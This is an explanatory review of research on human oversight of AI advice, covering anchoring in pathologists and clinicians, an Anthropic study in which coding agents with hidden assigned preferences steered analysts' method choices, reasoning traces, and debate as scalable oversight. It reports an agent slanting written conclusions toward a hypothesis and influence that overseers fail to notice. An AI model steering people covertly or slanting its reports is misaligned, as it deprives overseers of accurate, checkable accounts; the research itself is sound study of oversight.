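The experts' estimates were more accurate on average with the AI, but the experts became slightly worse at judging whether a sample had a high enough percentage of tumour cells for a common type of genetic test. The minimum is 25%, and Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. In 560 assessments, the experts abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one 38 times (7%) and a wrong answer for the AI's correct one 29 times.

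The 7% is a share of all assessments, including the many in which the AI was right or the expert was initially wrong. It would be higher as a share of the cases in which the expert was initially right, so it is hard to compare with a switch rate.

Rosbach and colleagues treat the weight on the AI's estimate, 0.44 over all the images, as evidence of anchoring, but part of it may come from looking at the images a second time. A pathologist who ignored the AI and looked at each image again would still tend to give a second estimate that resembled the AI's, because both depend on what is in the image. All the experts worked alone first and with the AI second, and no group did both rounds alone. A group like that would show how much of the shift, and how many of the 38 lost answers, came from taking a second look.

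Even if the AI caused the whole shift, a weight near one half isn't excessive for an adviser about as accurate as the person being advised. The experts also seem to have told good advice from bad to some extent. The weight on the AI's estimate was 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's own, and 0.30 when it was further away. A second look alone would produce some of that difference, since an expert whose first estimate was poor would be likely to improve on it.

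The countdown appears to have increased the AI's influence. Experts did not abandon more correct answers under the countdown, but the answers that replaced them were further from the truth. That difference is weak evidence, because there were only 19 cases in each condition. The evidence is better that experts gave the AI's estimate more weight, since a second measure of reliance also rose under the countdown, from 0.48 to 0.54. But hurried first estimates are less accurate, so they would predict the second estimates less well even if experts had not relied on the AI.

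Other experiments give mixed evidence on how time affects reliance on an AI. A tight time limit can plausibly increase reliance, but more time does not reliably reduce it. In the larger experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, extra time alone made little difference. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues on emissions figures, people who took longer missed fewer of the AI's errors but also rejected more of its correct figures. They chose their own pace, so the slower ones may simply have been more cautious.

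### Does expertise protect?

The pathologists with more experience relied less on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues sorted them into four bands, from under 5 years' experience to over 15. Reliance, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.06 with each band, or 0.18 from the least to the most experienced. Only 2 of the 28 pathologists had less than 5 years' experience, so the trend is uncertain at that end.

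Relying less on an AI helps only if the answers people reject are wrong. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports how often clinicians at different levels adopted an AI's diagnosis and how well they did when they did not adopt it.

| Clinicians | Adopted the AI's diagnosis after disagreeing | Correct after rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Professors | 50 of 76 (66%) | 11 of 26 (42%) |
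| Senior residents | 157 of 187 (84%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Junior residents | 188 of 236 (80%) | 8 of 48 (17%) |

Professors switched to the AI's diagnosis least often, but when they rejected it they were wrong more often than right. The AI was very accurate in this study, and 96% of the diagnoses that clinicians adopted from it were correct, so their overall switch rate of 79% was mostly justified. Professors and senior residents still got much better results than junior residents when they rejected the AI's diagnosis.

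Other results give less reason to expect expertise to protect people. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments made the same mistake as lay people. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians, like lay people, deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. Among the Greek teachers, the AI label had a clear effect on those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44 points on the harsh grade) but little or no effect on those with only a bachelor's degree. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because some groups' confidence intervals overlap.

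The findings conflict partly because "expertise" means different things in different studies. The pathologists and ear specialists had practised the task they were doing, and could compare the AI's answer with what they saw in an image. Vinas and colleagues invented a disease so that medical knowledge would be no help. A degree also doesn't make it easier to count correct answers on a list. The pattern is consistent with experts resisting a wrong answer when their knowledge gives them independent evidence about the case, and behaving much like anyone else when it doesn't. None of these experiments gave the same experts cases inside and outside their field, which would test this directly.

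### Confidence and attitudes to AI

Pathologists who were surer of their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, though this result was borderline statistically significant. But those who were surer of their estimates with the AI on the screen had relied on it more. The AI may have made them confident, or they may have felt confident because they had ended up agreeing with it. Average confidence rose from 3.30 without the AI to 3.64 with it, on a five-point scale. These results, and those for the general practitioners who became surer as their diagnoses got worse, suggest that an organisation can't use its overseers' confidence to decide which approvals need a second check.

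Confidence in their own judgement can also make people use an AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people who checked facts online gave an AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated how accurate their own information was. The radiologists Agarwal and colleagues studied had also given AI predictions too little weight.

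Studies disagree about whether people's attitudes to AI matter. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people who liked AI accepted more errors than sceptics did. Participants who had not taken the attitude survey performed much like the people who liked AI, so if they are typical of people who do this kind of work, the sceptics were the unusual group. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* similarly reports a correlation of 0.35 between how many of a biased AI's wrong classifications people accepted and how willing they were to trust AI in healthcare.

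Vinas and colleagues expected the same result but didn't find it. Neither physicians' general attitudes to AI nor their opinion of the AI in the experiment had a significant effect on how they distributed the drug. One possible reason is that distrust helps only when a person has another way to reach an answer. Someone who distrusts an AI's reading of an emissions table can check the table, but these physicians knew nothing about a patient except the label.

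### The effort of disagreeing

People also correct an AI less when disagreeing takes more work. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, the typing requirement reduced both useful and needless corrections, so overall accuracy stayed about the same. The requirement would still be a bad choice for an organisation that cares mainly about missed errors.

Offering a bonus, by contrast, had no meaningful effect on how many errors participants caught. Half of them could win a bonus worth more than a third of their basic pay if they finished in the most accurate 10%. Beck and colleagues suggest that people were already trying hard, or that the bonus was too small or too unlikely to matter. Some errors also required knowledge the participants didn't have, so a bonus could not have helped them catch those.

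Most participants rejected one of the AI's figures even though it was correct. The figure, from a BlackBerry report, looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the distinction between two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. People who lack the knowledge to check an answer can wrongly accept or reject it, depending on how plausible it looks.

Participants also did not slow down when a figure was wrong. They spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with a wrong figure and 55 seconds on tables with a correct one, so a supervisor could not have used review time alone to tell which approvals to check again.

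Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge whether the AI's figures are correct and another supply the right values for the figures the first group rejects. The first group would then do the same amount of work whichever answer they gave. Beck and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and it would leave another cause of low effort in place. The fact-checkers studied by Agarwal and colleagues put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, even before typing a correction became an issue.

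## What happens when the AI is an agent that works alongside the person?

In most experiments so far, people received a finished answer and then accepted, changed or rejected it. When people work with an AI agent, the agent writes code, runs it, reports the results and suggests a next step, while the person makes a series of smaller decisions on the way to a conclusion. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

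*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, Anthropic, October 2026) tested that assumption with 50 professional analysts who worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

### The experiment

The analysts practised causal inference, which uses data to work out what effect something had. They received data about a fictional farming cooperative that ran an advisory programme for its members. They had to estimate whether the programme made farms more productive, then recommend whether the cooperative should expand it or end it.

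The analysts had to make four choices of method, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, and OBOZ.UA's Ukrainian news report *ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями* gives the share of analysts who chose the option their agent favoured.

| Decision | Options | Chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
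| How to weight the farms | Every farm equally, or by production | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Levels adjustment, or difference-in-differences | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | The full membership, or only enrolled farms | 81% |

The third choice is between levels adjustment and difference-in-differences. Levels adjustment compares the productivity of enrolled farms with that of other farms, after allowing for known differences between them. Difference-in-differences compares how much each group's productivity changed over time. A competent analyst could prefer either, because levels adjustment can mislead if the groups differ in ways nobody recorded, and difference-in-differences can mislead if they were already changing at different rates.

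For each analyst and each decision, a hidden coin flip set which option the agent would favour. A fifth coin flip did the same for the final recommendation. According to *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a report by the Romanian news agency Mediafax, the agents were instructed to argue for their option without misrepresenting the data, and to give it up if the evidence went against it. The analysts did not know that their agent had an assigned preference.

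Because the agents' preferences were random, analysts who ignored them would still have matched them about 50% of the time, whichever methods the analysts preferred. A match rate well above 50% therefore means that the agents influenced the analysts.

### How often analysts followed the agent

On average, analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of the method decisions, but some of those choices would have matched anyway. A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, so comparing the two outcomes gives a better measure of its influence. Analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. The difference would be the same if 72% of analysts always followed the agent and the rest ignored it.

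Few analysts can have escaped the influence entirely. If the four choices were independent, the rates in the table imply that about 55% of analysts would side with their agent on all four (0.92 × 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.81), compared with about 6% by chance.

The agent spoke first on 77% of decisions, so the analyst usually heard a case for one option before stating a preference. On the others, the analyst had already taken a side, as in a judge-advisor experiment. In these cases, analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other side and 6% of the time when it agreed with them.

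Analysts changed their minds 6% of the time without any push from the agent. This baseline let Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate that the agent's disagreement raised the rate by 53 percentage points. The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues had no such baseline.

That estimate probably rests on few decisions. If the 77% applies to the method choices, analysts spoke first on about 46 of the 200, and the agent contradicted them on roughly half of those. The true switch rate could therefore be well above or below 60%, but a 53-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

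Among analysts who had taken a side first, 60% of those who disagreed with the agent switched to its option, and 94% of those who already agreed kept it. These rates average to about three quarters, which isn't far below the overall rate of 86%, so asking the person first may protect their judgement only a little in an ongoing conversation.

### From small choices to a recommendation

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured ending the programme. After adjusting for differences between participants, Herdağdelen and colleagues estimated an effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069).

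TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian commentary on the study, adds that the unadjusted result was significant (p = 0.037), but that both tests were one-tailed, so they could detect an effect only in the expected direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double both p-values, putting them above the usual 0.05 threshold. But the study doesn't show that the direct effect was zero either. The 17-point estimate is so uncertain that it is compatible with anything from a small effect in the opposite direction to an effect of about 40 points in the expected direction.

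Herdağdelen and colleagues also tested whether the agent's preference could lead analysts to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate. The estimated effect was 23 points, again too uncertain to count as a finding (p = 0.110).

The effect was weaker partly because the analysts had a rule to apply by then. OBOZ.UA reports that their set threshold was a productivity gain of 3–4%. An analyst whose estimate was well above or below that range had little left to decide. However, her estimate depended on the four choices of method, which the agent had heavily influenced.

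The agent's assigned preferences on the four method choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The prediction used only the coin flips that assigned the preferences, not the analysts' actual choices or the agent's view of what the cooperative should do.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. A cooperative has 80 small farms, which together grow 20% of its crop, and 20 large farms, which grow the other 80%. The programme raises yields by 6% on small farms and 1% on large ones. The average gain depends on the weighting:

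- with every farm counted equally, it is 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 1% = 5%
- with farms weighted by production, it is 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1% = 2%

The first figure is above the threshold and the second is below it. Both are correct, because one describes the average farm and the other describes the cooperative's total crop.

Suppose that analysts follow the agent on weighting 90% of the time, as they did in the experiment, and then apply the threshold strictly. If the agent favours equal weights, 90% of them will recommend expansion, compared with 10% if it favours weighting by production. The agent can therefore change the share who recommend expansion by 80 percentage points without discussing the recommendation. An analyst could reject any advice the agent gave on the recommendation, citing her own 5% estimate, and believe that she had reached an independent conclusion.

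The real task had four such choices, which could push the estimate in different directions, so their influence on the recommendation would have been less regular than in this example. The evidence for this influence is also weaker than the evidence on the method choices. The 82% comes from an exploratory analysis that excludes some analysts, because they could also recommend an extension. The published percentages imply that only about 37 of the 50 gave one of the two clear recommendations. Of these, the coin flips predicted about 30 correctly and the simple guess about 23, a difference of seven or eight people. A prediction rule that works on so few people may do worse on a new group.

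A reviewer of the finished analysis would have trouble seeing any of this, because the code runs correctly and the recommendation follows from the estimate. Turner warns that an analysis can look sound while depending heavily on judgement calls its author barely considered. In the farming example, a reviewer would find the problem only by redoing the calculation with the other weighting.

### What the analysts noticed

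After the task, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. Of those who answered the final questionnaire, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Yet the agent had influenced them about as much as it had those who gave it more of the credit, according to OBOZ.UA. Mediafax reports that analysts who followed the agent closely were about as confident in their conclusions as the others. An organisation therefore couldn't have identified the most influenced analysts by asking how confident they were or whose work the recommendation was.

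The analysts also had to justify their choices, and 77% of them repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word. (The agent also spoke first on 77% of decisions, but the match is a coincidence.) Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

These figures are weaker evidence of unawareness than they may seem, because someone explaining why she chose a measure will give her reasons and may not think to add where she heard them. The analysts probably knew some of the arguments already, since the options were standard. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along.

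The Algorithmic Bridge's *Anthropic Just Gave You a Reason to Stop Working With AI* goes further, claiming that readers would convince themselves the decision had been entirely their own. The results don't support that. Nearly half of the respondents did not rate the recommendation as mainly theirs, and the question concerned the step where the agent's direct influence was weakest. An analyst who compared her estimate with the threshold could fairly call the recommendation her own, though she may have overlooked how much the agent had shaped the estimate.

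Research on anchoring shows more clearly that people can misjudge what influenced them. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which estate agents and undergraduates saw property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents averaged seven to nine years of experience, but the prices anchored them just as heavily as they anchored the students. The students admitted that the listing price had influenced them, while the estate agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their professional judgement.

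Turner concludes from the Anthropic study that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. This is a problem for any organisation that relies on staff to declare when an AI shaped their work, because even an honest declaration can omit the AI's influence. Herdağdelen and colleagues could detect that influence only because they had assigned the agent's preferences at random.

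### Influence without error

Both options were defensible in every decision, so the 86% does not measure errors or over-reliance. TecnoAndroid similarly objects that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument does not mean giving up one's intellectual autonomy. An analyst with no strong preference between two acceptable methods saves time by taking the agent's suggestion, without losing accuracy.

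The objection is right about any single choice, but it has limits because the coin flip decided which option the agent argued for. Had the coin landed the other way, most analysts would have accepted the other option. The agent's arguments persuaded them, but hearing only one side did not help them work out which option suited the cooperative better. OBOZ.UA's account suggests that this happens because experts often start an analysis without a settled position and form one as they work. If the agent makes a persuasive case for one option during that time, they may adopt its assumptions without giving the alternative enough thought.

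Any harm would appear across many decisions, as it did in the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues. If research teams use models with the same preferences, their findings may look independent even though they share a starting point.

Suppose ten teams analyse the cooperative in the earlier example. Without an AI agent, five weight farms equally and report a gain of 5%, while the other five weight them by production and report 2%. A reader can see that the answer depends on the method. If all ten use an agent that favours equal weights, and follow it 90% of the time, nine will report 5% and one will report 2%. The reader will probably think the nine results confirm one another and dismiss the tenth, although the evidence about the programme is the same.

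Herdağdelen and colleagues worry that AI preferences could settle important questions in science and policy this way, including in AI safety research. The people responsible for those decisions would not have chosen the preferences and might not know about them.

The preprint co-authored by Capraro did measure error by giving people wrong advice in five experiments with 3,132 participants. TecnoAndroid reports that participants' confidence nearly doubled, and that paying for correct answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect of the advice only slightly. The Anthropic study can't show how often the analysts would have accepted an indefensible method. The analysts might well have rejected such a method, since the pathologists gave less weight to poor advice.

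### How far the results apply

The researchers deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences to measure the effect. In ordinary use, an agent may lay out both options or have no clear preference. OBOZ.UA notes that the influence could then be weaker, depending on the analyst's own views, how clearly the task is defined and how the model behaves. The 86% figure therefore applies to agents set up to advocate, and the figure for everyday use of Claude Code could be much lower.

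The study also used a single synthetic task, on a subject new to the analysts. They knew how to estimate a programme's effect, but someone who had studied farms for years might have had firm views on whether to measure yield by land or by cost, and might have followed the agent less. However, analysts often work on data from fields they don't know well, and for them the task was fairly realistic.

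The researchers registered their hypotheses only after 17 participants had begun. Registration commits researchers to their predictions and analysis in advance, so they cannot adjust either to fit the results. Late registration is unlikely to explain a 72-point effect on a measure as simple as which option people chose. It is a greater concern for the borderline result on the final recommendation, where a small change in the analysis moves the p-value across the threshold.

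Another 11 analysts chose to work without an agent and were less experienced on average. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the 50 analysts with the agent, and 6 of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with 3 of the 50. The difference in errors is unlikely to be chance, but it may be due to experience rather than the agent. If the agent accounts for even part of it, keeping experts away from agents to preserve their independence would increase serious errors. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to assign analysts at random to work with or without an agent.

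Other agents may influence people in different ways. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) compared Claude Code with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Claude Code tried nearly three times as many versions of its analyses as Codex or the human teams, but its estimates for most outcomes stayed in line with the human consensus. When the researchers told it to select findings that supported a hypothesis, its estimates barely changed, but its written conclusions almost always presented the evidence as supportive. An overseer who checked only the numbers would have missed this slant, whereas in the farming study the agent's influence was already in the numbers, so checking the wording of the recommendation would not have revealed it.

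## Do explanations help people catch a wrong AI answer?

An AI that explains its answers should be easier to oversee, because a person can judge the reasons instead of taking the answer on trust. Suppose an AI scores a summary of an article 5 out of 10, explaining that the summary gives a dose of 20 mg and the article gives 2 mg. The reviewer can look up the dose in the article. If it is also 20 mg there, she knows the AI made a mistake and can raise the score.

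Now suppose the AI's reason is that the summary "oversimplifies the findings". Almost every summary does, so she can't refute the reason, and the 5 looks more plausible than it did on its own. If anchoring works through selective accessibility, a vague explanation strengthens the anchor by supplying evidence that fits the number.

### Explanations that persuade

By 2020, several experiments appeared to show that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that, in the experiments they reviewed, the AI alone did better than people with its help. In one experiment, people judging the nutritional content of food scored 46% alone and 74% with an AI that explained its answers, while the AI alone scored 75%. The explanations could have produced this gain just by persuading people to copy the AI.

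Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. The explanation for a review was usually highlighted words chosen by LIME, a tool that estimates how much each word contributed to a model's prediction. The explanation for a law question was a short argument written by a person.

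On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words the answer was based on. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either. They tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only the AI's confidence. Most people working alone had judged those reviews correctly, so the AI's mistakes may have been obvious enough to make participants wary of it. But the AI was wrong on only 8 of the 50 reviews in each set and 7 of the 20 law questions, and every group saw the same ones, so a few unusual items could explain the difference between tasks.

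### Explanations that are easy to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) used mazes to test their suspicion that people accept explanations without checking them when checking takes as much work as doing the task. Participants had to pick the true exit from four, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the AI's chosen exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

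The first study had 340 participants and used small (10 × 10 squares), medium (25 × 25) and large (50 × 50) mazes. Without explanations, people accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in small ones. The highlighted path made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, although the researchers had predicted that it would help in medium ones. In large mazes, it reduced over-reliance. It also raised overall accuracy there, so people had not just become more suspicious of everything the AI suggested.

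In a second study, the explanation was a list of directions, such as "left, up, right, up". The list gave the same route as the highlighted path, but people had to trace it through the maze themselves. They accepted wrong answers about as often as people who had no explanation.

Vasconcelos and colleagues then made the errors easier to see by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. However, a program that can colour the path at the point of the error can also reject the answer without human help. Most oversight needs a person because no such program is available.

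The researchers explain these results in terms of costs and benefits. A simple version of their argument is that checking is worthwhile when:

chance that the AI is wrong × value of correcting it > cost of checking

In another of their studies, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze than when they earned 1 cent. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time and checking always reveals the right exit, checking is worth an average of 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower. The bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment, which few participants could win, had no such effect.

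If the AI were wrong only 1% of the time, checking an answer would be worth half a cent even at the higher rate. Overseers therefore have less reason to check each answer as an AI improves, and an explanation has to make checking easier if they are to keep doing it.

Most of the results fit the idea that explanations help people catch wrong answers when they make the answers easier to check. Following a highlighted path through a large maze takes much less effort than solving the maze. Highlighted words in a beer review save little effort, because a person still has to read the rest to know whether the reviewer liked the beer. Checking an argument about a law question can take as much thought as answering the question.

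The mazes' second advantage was that a wrong path always crossed a wall, so anyone who followed it would find the fault. Highlighted words don't reveal a wrong answer this way. A negative review may contain several warm phrases, and highlighting them does not show that the review as a whole is negative. An explanation helps people catch errors if checking it is easier than doing the task, and if a wrong answer leaves a visible fault in it.

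### When people disagree with the AI more often

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, measured responses to right and wrong advice separately, so that people who distrusted all advice would not appear to be good at spotting errors. In their preregistered experiment, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each participant saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and an AI's verdict. Three car experts had decided the correct answers, and the AI's verdict matched them for 75% of the listings in the pool.

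Some participants also saw the verdicts the AI reached from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. Some saw written explanations, and some saw both these verdicts and the explanations.

| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
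| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Participants who saw the most information made the most correct decisions but caught the fewest wrong verdicts. They followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, which raised their accuracy because it was usually right. Even so, accepting every verdict would have given them 75% accuracy.

Across all four groups, people overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. Someone who overrode the AI equally often but at random would have rejected correct advice in 22.9% of trials and wrong advice in 7.6%. Participants were therefore only slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad.

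Suppose a manager worried about over-reliance tells these participants to be more sceptical, and they override 40% of verdicts with the same mix of good and bad overrides as before. In every 100 trials, they would catch about 3 more wrong verdicts but reject about 6.5 more correct ones, so their accuracy would fall from 63.9% to about 60.4%. The change would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong verdict did more than about twice as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

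Bansal and colleagues had found something similar. When their AI had low confidence, one version of the explanation also gave reasons for its second most likely answer. People followed the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. On law questions, a person who rejects the AI's answer still has to choose correctly among the other three.

When a car's photographs and specifications led to the same verdict, showing people this raised the rate at which they followed correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but cut the rate at which they overrode wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the two verdicts conflicted, showing them made almost no difference.

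Mishra and colleagues chose the listings so that the AI was right equally often whether its separate verdicts agreed or not. Participants had no way to know this, and two sources that agree usually deserve more trust. But both verdicts came from the same model, which may make the same mistake twice. The results for wrong advice come from only eight listings with agreeing verdicts and eight with conflicting ones.

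The evidence on explanations is less clear. They increased correct decisions in the planned one-sided test (p = 0.025), but the lower end of a two-sided interval is at or barely above zero. People who saw explanations followed correct advice more often than those who didn't (74.6% against 69.9%) and overrode wrong advice at about the same rate (37.7% against 40.0%). The researchers found no sign that the explanations' influence depended on whether the advice was right, so this pattern may not reflect better judgement. There were also three times as many correct verdicts as wrong ones, which made a change in responses to correct advice easier to detect.

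### Reading a language model's reasoning

Many current AI models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users may see this reasoning trace or a summary of it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether seeing either one helps people who can't solve the problem themselves. High school graduates judged eight answers, four of them wrong, to hard questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each group had 25 people.

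| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An explanation of why the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces lead people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures don't show this for wrong answers, which people accepted just as often without the trace. The one-sided explanation fits the conclusion better, but each rate comes from only about 100 judgements, so a difference of 4 points could easily be chance. The safest reading is that people accepted more than half of the wrong answers whether they had the full trace or no explanation.

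Participants seem to have used their impression of the trace to judge the answer. They accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they didn't. They judged more accurately when they found the trace unhelpful (67% against 56%), because most of those answers were wrong. A trace that reads well is therefore poor evidence that the answer is right, though one that makes no sense may be a useful warning.

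People do better when asked to find a fault in the reasoning itself. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted single errors in short solutions to arithmetic, logic and factual problems. They showed 50 participants each problem in six formats. With plain step-by-step reasoning, people found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly flagged 7.7% of correct solutions. When the model first set out a plan and then carried it out, those figures were 57.1% and 19.2%. Yet more people preferred the planned format (26%) than the plain one (22%).

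The high score for plain reasoning probably overstates what an overseer would achieve. The solutions averaged fewer than four steps, and participants knew they were looking for mistakes. They also saw the same problem in several formats, so a correct version could have helped them find the error in a faulty one. Each format had at most 50 responses, split between correct and faulty solutions. Still, the result gives organisations a reason not to choose a format by asking overseers which they prefer.

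How often people notice an error also depends on the kind of error. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each saw one case in which an AI judged whether someone's behaviour was morally acceptable and gave its reasoning. Participants reported an error in 69% of the explanations that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with invented details, but in only 39% of those that left out an important step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of sound explanations, so some of the 39% were probably guesses. Confident wording made people less likely to report errors, but it did not noticeably change how much they agreed with the verdict or trusted the AI.

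Park and colleagues found that participants who agreed with the AI's verdict were less likely to report an error in its reasoning. This could be confirmation bias, but participants answered the question about errors before the one about agreement, so they may have disagreed with the verdict because they had found a mistake.

None of these experiments can show whether reading the AI's reasoning anchors people on its answer, because no group saw the reasoning without the answer. The same is true of the LIME highlights, which always appeared beside the AI's verdict on the review. If some people had seen only the highlighted words, researchers could have separated how much the words helped from how much the verdict influenced people.

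An accurate view of how a model works can also distract people from the case in front of them. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who saw how a model reached its predictions could become less likely to notice its large errors. The researchers suggest this happened because people had concentrated on the model's reasoning.

### What an explanation needs to support checking

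An explanation helps people check an AI's answer when it contains specific claims that they can compare with something other than the AI. For example, a reviewer can check a claim about a dose if the explanation quotes the sentence in the summary and points to the passage in the article. Palod and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

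A favourable judgement needs more support than an unfavourable one, because one confirmed error can justify a low score, but a high score implies that the whole summary is sound. The explanation could support a high score by matching every claim in the summary to a passage in the article, which would make an unsupported claim stand out. The reviewer still wouldn't see what the summary had left out. She would need a list of what such a summary should cover, made without the AI, because omissions are the errors people are most likely to miss.

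An explanation can help someone check an answer even if it doesn't describe how the AI reached it. A path that leads through a maze without crossing a wall proves the exit is right, however the AI found it. But an overseer who wants to know whether a hiring system used an applicant's race does need to know how the system reached its decision. Lim and colleagues cite evidence that a model's written reasoning can fail to reflect the factors that determined its answer, so the overseer would need separate evidence, such as whether the decision changes when only the applicant's race is changed.

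For some judgements, no plain fact shows that an answer is wrong. In the farming study by Herdağdelen and colleagues, both options were defensible at every step. An analyst could have checked each of the agent's arguments and found nothing wrong, but she would still have lacked the case for the other option.

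## Do debate and similar oversight methods protect a judge who knows the AI's answer?

Debate gives an overseer a case for the other option, which the analysts in the farming study lacked. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a method of scalable oversight, the attempt to let judges check AI systems more capable than themselves. Two AIs argue for different answers to a question, and a judge decides which is right. The method depends on false claims being harder to defend than to expose, which would give the debater with the correct answer an advantage.

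Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. In the usual version, the AI defends an answer chosen by coin flip. In open consultancy, the AI chooses the answer, which is much closer to what happens when people ask a chatbot for advice.

### What the judge knows at each step

Suppose the reviewer has to decide whether a summary is accurate. Asked directly, the AI would say that it is inaccurate.

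| Step | Consultancy | Open consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing sides | A coin flip makes the AI argue for "accurate". She doesn't know its own answer. | The AI chooses to argue for "inaccurate". She doesn't know its answer yet. | One copy of the AI has to argue for each side. She doesn't know its own answer. |
| 2. First arguments | She reads a case for "accurate", which may or may not be the AI's own answer. | She reads a case for "inaccurate" and now knows the AI's answer. | She reads a case for each side and can't tell which one the AI would choose. |
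| 3. Exchange | She asks questions. Weak replies may hint that the AI doesn't believe its side. | She asks questions, knowing the AI's answer. | The debaters rebut each other. A weaker case may hint at the AI's own answer. |
| 4. Decision | She accepts or rejects a case without having been told the AI's answer. | She accepts or rejects the AI's answer. | She chooses between two cases without having been told the AI's answer. |

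The hints in the third step may be real. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used an AI judge and found that debaters argued more persuasively for positions that matched their prior beliefs.

### Hiding the answer with a coin flip

Suppose the AI judges 90% of summaries correctly. When it chooses its own side, that choice multiplies the odds of the answer by 0.9/0.1, or 9, before the reviewer has considered the argument. When a coin flip decides the side, the AI defends the wrong answer as often as the right one, so the odds are multiplied by 0.5/0.5, or 1. The formula from Rastogi and colleagues raises this factor to the power β, which still gives 1. If the reviewer knows about the coin flip, the AI's record gives her no reason to favour its side, so she has to judge the argument.

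The coin flip removes the judge's reason to defer, but it may not remove anchoring in the strict sense. Tversky and Kahneman found that people's estimates moved towards a number even when it came from a wheel of fortune. A judge in a consultancy still hears only one answer and the evidence for it, whereas a judge in a debate hears the case for both answers.

In ordinary use, the AI's answer usually exists before the review begins, for example as a diagnosis in the file or a proposed command on the screen. People also consult an AI because they want its answer, and an organisation whose AI is right 90% of the time would gain little by making it defend the wrong answer in half of cases.

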